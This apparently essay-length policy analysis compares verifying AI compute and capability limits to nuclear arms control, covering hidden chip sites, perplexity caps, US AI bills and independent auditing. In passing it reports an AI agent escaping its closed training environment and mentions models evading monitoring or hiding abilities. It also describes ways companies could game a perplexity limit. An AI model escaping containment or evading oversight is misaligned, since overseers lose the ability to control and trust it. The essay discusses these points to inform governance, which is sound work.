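A cheater would need something like 100,000 hidden chips for most of a year to exceed a limit of 10^27 operations. If the limit were 10^24, they could break the treaty in a month at a site too small for satellites to recognise. Whether the instruments are good enough therefore depends on where negotiators set the limit, which depends on which models they consider dangerous.

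Progress in AI makes the problem harder. If training became three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over two years, so a treaty would have to keep lowering its limit to cover the same abilities. Developers are also learning to spread one training run over many small sites, each of which may look harmless. All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. When they considered deliberate concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they thought the largest would be difficult to conceal. They based the 10,000-chip figure on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

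Strategists would have to judge how much a hidden site would matter. A few hidden missiles made little difference when both sides kept hundreds, but the owner of a trained model can copy it, so one successful secret training run might matter more than one secret bomb. However, running many copies also takes chips, and a country that had hidden only a few thousand could not use its model on a large scale.

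Koopmanschap and Barten did not address what should happen after inspectors find a violation. Fred Iklé complained of the same gap in 1961, when experts had studied detection far more than its consequences. Koopmanschap and Barten also did not work out how the United States and China would check each other, or how much legal and commercial objections would interfere. The table divides the work by discipline.

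| Step | Engineers | Lawyers | Strategists and political scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count chips | Track chips from factory to data centre | Define which chips the treaty covers | Win over the countries that make them |
| Inspect declared sites | Install cameras and check building plans | Set rights of entry and protect trade secrets | Judge what inspectors might learn about military work |
| Check how owners use the chips | Measure power use and re-run samples | Decide who must prove what | Decide how much doubt is tolerable |
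| Search for hidden sites | Study satellite images and power records | Protect whistleblowers | Estimate who would gain by cheating |
| Respond to a violation | Confirm the evidence | Choose who rules on disputes | Make a penalty believable |

The rows depend on each other. For example, a lawyer who exempts small groups of chips to spare universities the paperwork may create a loophole for cheaters if engineers have meanwhile learned to join small groups together.

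### The dispute over what to limit

Counting operations is only one way to limit AI. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based on how well a model predicts text and on other measurements. Developers would agree not to exceed a common limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to pass a specific milestone. Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores to start the discussion.

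Perplexity is a measure of how uncertain a model is about what comes next in a text it has not seen. If the text has N tokens and the model gave the i-th correct token a probability pᵢ, then

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ]

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity and call it the pretraining loss.

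On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Altman and Brockman did not name a first limit, an inspector or a penalty. Louis Sohn and Iklé had worked on inspection and penalties in nuclear arms control.

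Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own curve, but gave three objections to using loss as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) ("Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit"), sets out the objections with figures.

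Kaplan's first objection was that perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity on OpenAI's graph, although they came out almost three years apart. This suggests that nearly all the progress between them came from training after pretraining.

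A limit on perplexity could still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among downloadable models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 per cent as fast as it did among the best downloadable models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the best models gained 10 points a year, they would gain about 5 under a limit. Ivanov was unsure whether this would hold for the leading companies, which would put more effort into later training if a limit left them no other way to improve.

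Kaplan also thought companies could easily evade the limit. Suppose a standard bans models with a perplexity below 4.5 and a company has one that scores 4. If it trains the model to give one token in every hundred a probability of only one in a million, the score rises to about 4.53 and the ban no longer applies, although the model can do nearly everything it did before. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a more extreme example. A model that never used the letter Z could still be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite.

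Honest companies could also get scores that aren't comparable. Suppose two models each give the right word a probability of one in 16. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 16. If the other splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, although it predicts the text no better. Measuring prediction error per character instead of per token would remove this distortion, and Larsen and colleagues thought an outside body could fairly easily prepare a common test text. Soviet and American seismologists had no such remedy in 1959, when their formulas gave different magnitudes for the same explosion.

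The third objection is that if rules limited only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, just as a tax or quota on one input usually leads firms to use more of another. Kaplan considers reinforcement learning more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong aims. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

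Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still favoured a limit. They wanted technical auditors to read the training code and data, and to give suspicious models extra training that might bring out hidden abilities. They also worried that companies unable to train better models would keep discovering how to, and could improve their models very quickly if the limit ended or someone broke it. Herman Kahn had a similar worry about the collapse of disarmament agreements.

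Kaplan's figures show that perplexity cannot be the only measure. He proposed that developers also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. But better measures would not settle how capable a model can be before it is too dangerous to build. Like the value of a test ban in 1958, that is not a question for physicists or computer scientists to settle. OpenAI's leaders wrote that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they did not propose a way for society to decide.

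### The case for a joint field

In 2019 the legal scholar Matthijs Maas drew three lessons for military AI from nuclear history. Norms that institutions have adopted can slow the spread of a weapon. Organised communities of experts can help bring about arms control, a lesson he took from Adler's account of the ABM Treaty. Many military AI systems will remain prone to accidents that nobody can fully prevent, so a government's assurance that humans are in control is not enough.

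The lesson about accidents is a good reason to combine disciplines. An engineer can estimate how often a system gives a false alarm, but an officer's response to one depends on training, orders and fear of blame. Adler's history only partly supports the lesson about experts, because the ABM Treaty also had to wait for favourable political and financial conditions. But experts can have a text ready for when conditions are right, as ACDA did with the limited test ban.

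A similar opportunity came in the summer of 2026, when more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues then spent most of a week working out proposals for American regulation, published as *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). They admitted that these were less polished than their earlier plan for an international agreement. Scher and his colleagues had finished their draft treaty the previous November. So some ideas were ready, but the domestic rules, which Congress could pass without waiting for China, were among the least developed.

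AI auditing may lack trained people as well as ideas. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor who can read training code, recognise a disguised score and write a finding that survives a legal challenge needs an unusual education. Universities began to train arms control specialists in large numbers only in the 1970s, more than ten years after the government first needed them.

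A joint field could also clarify the vocabulary. Several groups now call for "pacing" AI but mean different things by it. Pachocki wants a ceiling that developers raise as monitoring improves. A bill in Congress would allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that his company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

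These policies can have different effects. Suppose models improve by 15 points a year. A ceiling at today's level stops progress until someone raises the ceiling. A growth limit of 5 points a year allows a 15-point gain over three years. A 14-day wait delays one use of each new model but doesn't limit the model's capability. The policies also need different evidence: a capability test for the ceiling, a series of comparable tests for the growth limit, and records of how a company used its model for the wait. "Stability" caused similar confusion in 1960, when Schelling and Wiesner used it for aims that could conflict.

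### Objections and replies

Some people may think this field already exists. Ord's and Caputo's papers are examples, as is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by thirteen authors on how California is carrying out its law on advanced AI. A new label or another set of conferences would add little.

But the existing work is uneven. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals overlapped heavily, with most measures being slight variants of the same approach. The proposals focused mostly on monitoring known chips and less on finding hidden ones, and none tested whether its measures would still work as dangerous training came to need fewer chips. Independent groups that choose their own topics can easily duplicate each other's work.

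Private companies also hold much of the knowledge. In 1958 the government owned the secrets and could clear outside scientists to see them, but today the best evidence about the pace of AI belongs to competing companies. Outsiders could not have had the perplexity debate in any detail before Pachocki published OpenAI's scores. METR, an independent evaluator, had studied Anthropic's progress from the inside, but its public report had redactions. Mowshowitz quotes a policy advocate who suspected that the full version contained comparable scores.

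Outside pressure can get companies to disclose some of this. On 30 November Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its scores, and Kaplan released a curve four days later. But Kaplan presented it as a response to OpenAI, and in both cases the company decided what to release. Researchers who rely on voluntary disclosure may lose it when they are most critical of the company. A law giving independent experts access would be more dependable, and those experts would need enough technical skill to know what to ask for.

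AI is also harder to count than missiles. A missile remains one missile after a software update, but a company can make an existing model much more capable with further training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* argues that limits on computing power have this problem, because different kinds of training yield different gains for the same number of operations. The perplexity figures show the same weakness in another measure. Someone could conclude that a field modelled on arms control would spend years refining the wrong measure.

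Early arms controllers could not count nuclear stockpiles well. Negotiators later limited missiles and launchers, which they could count, and accepted more uncertainty about stored warheads. Regulators might be able to limit AI chips in the same way for a time, because chips are physical objects made in a few factories. But a limit on launchers also caps how many warheads a country can fire, while a limit on chips weakens every year as better training methods let the same chips do more. This makes it more important for the people who write the rules to work with people who know how fast the methods are changing.

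One objection concerns who would run the field. Matias, who studies technology with the communities it affects, drew lessons for AI from Wilson's history of the arms control advisers. One is that industry insiders can steer policy if they define words such as "safety" and "alignment", as the advisers did with "stability". Another is that the public should ask how experts with inside knowledge got their positions and who gains from their claims. Matias also suspects that well-funded experts who warn of future catastrophe may be building something like the military-industrial complex, with secure jobs for themselves, while drawing attention away from harms people can already see.

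A leaked draft bill shows why the first of these warnings matters. In October 2026 Politico published a proposal that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. It would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained sensible policies that Congress should act on. No test of a model produces a figure in dollars or deaths, so decisions under such a law would depend heavily on whose forecasts the government accepted.

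Matias's suspicion about future harms is less convincing as a general rule. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped its closed training environment. A warning can serve someone's interests and still be correct, as Wohlstetter's warning about exposed bombers was.

Matias wants governments, universities, non-profit groups and auditing firms to offer stable jobs to people who can evaluate AI independently, as they do for medicines and cars. He acknowledges that this too is an argument about money. On this view, the danger Wilson described is a reason to build the field with separate funding. Disclosure rules would help but might not be enough, since Matias reports that in Wilson's history insiders used even conflict-of-interest policies to protect themselves. The White House deadline raises the problem again, because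 a company that hires its own auditor can also replace one whose findings it dislikes.

AI governance needs a founding moment less than arms control did in 1960, because people already do this work and publish it. It still needs secure posts outside AI companies, legal access to what those companies know, and more work on what happens after someone breaks a rule. All three depend more on legislatures and funders than on scholars.

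### A regulator or a research agency

In early December 2026, Congress was considering three serious bills on advanced AI. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. ACDA had no such power over the companies that made weapons.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act | ACDA, 1961 |
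|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main approach | Federal safety standards | Licences for advanced models | Evaluation without binding federal standards | Research, policy advice and negotiation |
| Who does the testing | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Nobody; ACDA could run inspections but never did |
| Can it block a dangerous product? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

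The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three and the only one with a sponsor from each party. On 19 November its sponsors had only an outline, which the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A discussion draft, ready about two weeks later, would let CAISI require companies to keep within limits on the growth of their models' capabilities, or on the resources they use to develop them, and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

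A regulator of this kind would do much to solve the problem of private knowledge. Evaluators inside a company could see its training methods, test a model before the company's own staff used it, and notice a manipulated perplexity score. An agency like ACDA would have to ask for such information. Regular testing would also give officials practical experience, which ACDA's staff never got from inspections.

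But a regulator that must rule on one model after another may have little time for problems with no deadline, such as how to find a hidden data centre of 1,000 chips. Busy departments had neglected such research before ACDA existed. The Commerce Department also exists largely to promote American business, so its officials may hesitate to stop a leading American product. McCloy had a similar worry about the State Department in 1961.

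The three bills, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, deal with American developers. An agreement with China would need negotiators who understood chips and inspectors whom both governments accepted. Lifland and colleagues suggest starting at home and extending the rules abroad later. They argue that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from and fewer methods to steal. The evaluators' experience would later be useful in negotiations if someone had the job of adapting it. Many of the hardest parts of an international treaty would still be missing, because American courts can enforce the law against companies but no court could compel the United States or China to admit inspectors.

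Research and drafting can also begin sooner than most of the measures in the SAFE AI Act, because they impose no duties on anyone. The act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months, which means July 2028 if Congress passed the bill in January 2027. ACDA had its two draft test-ban treaties ready within eleven months of its founding.
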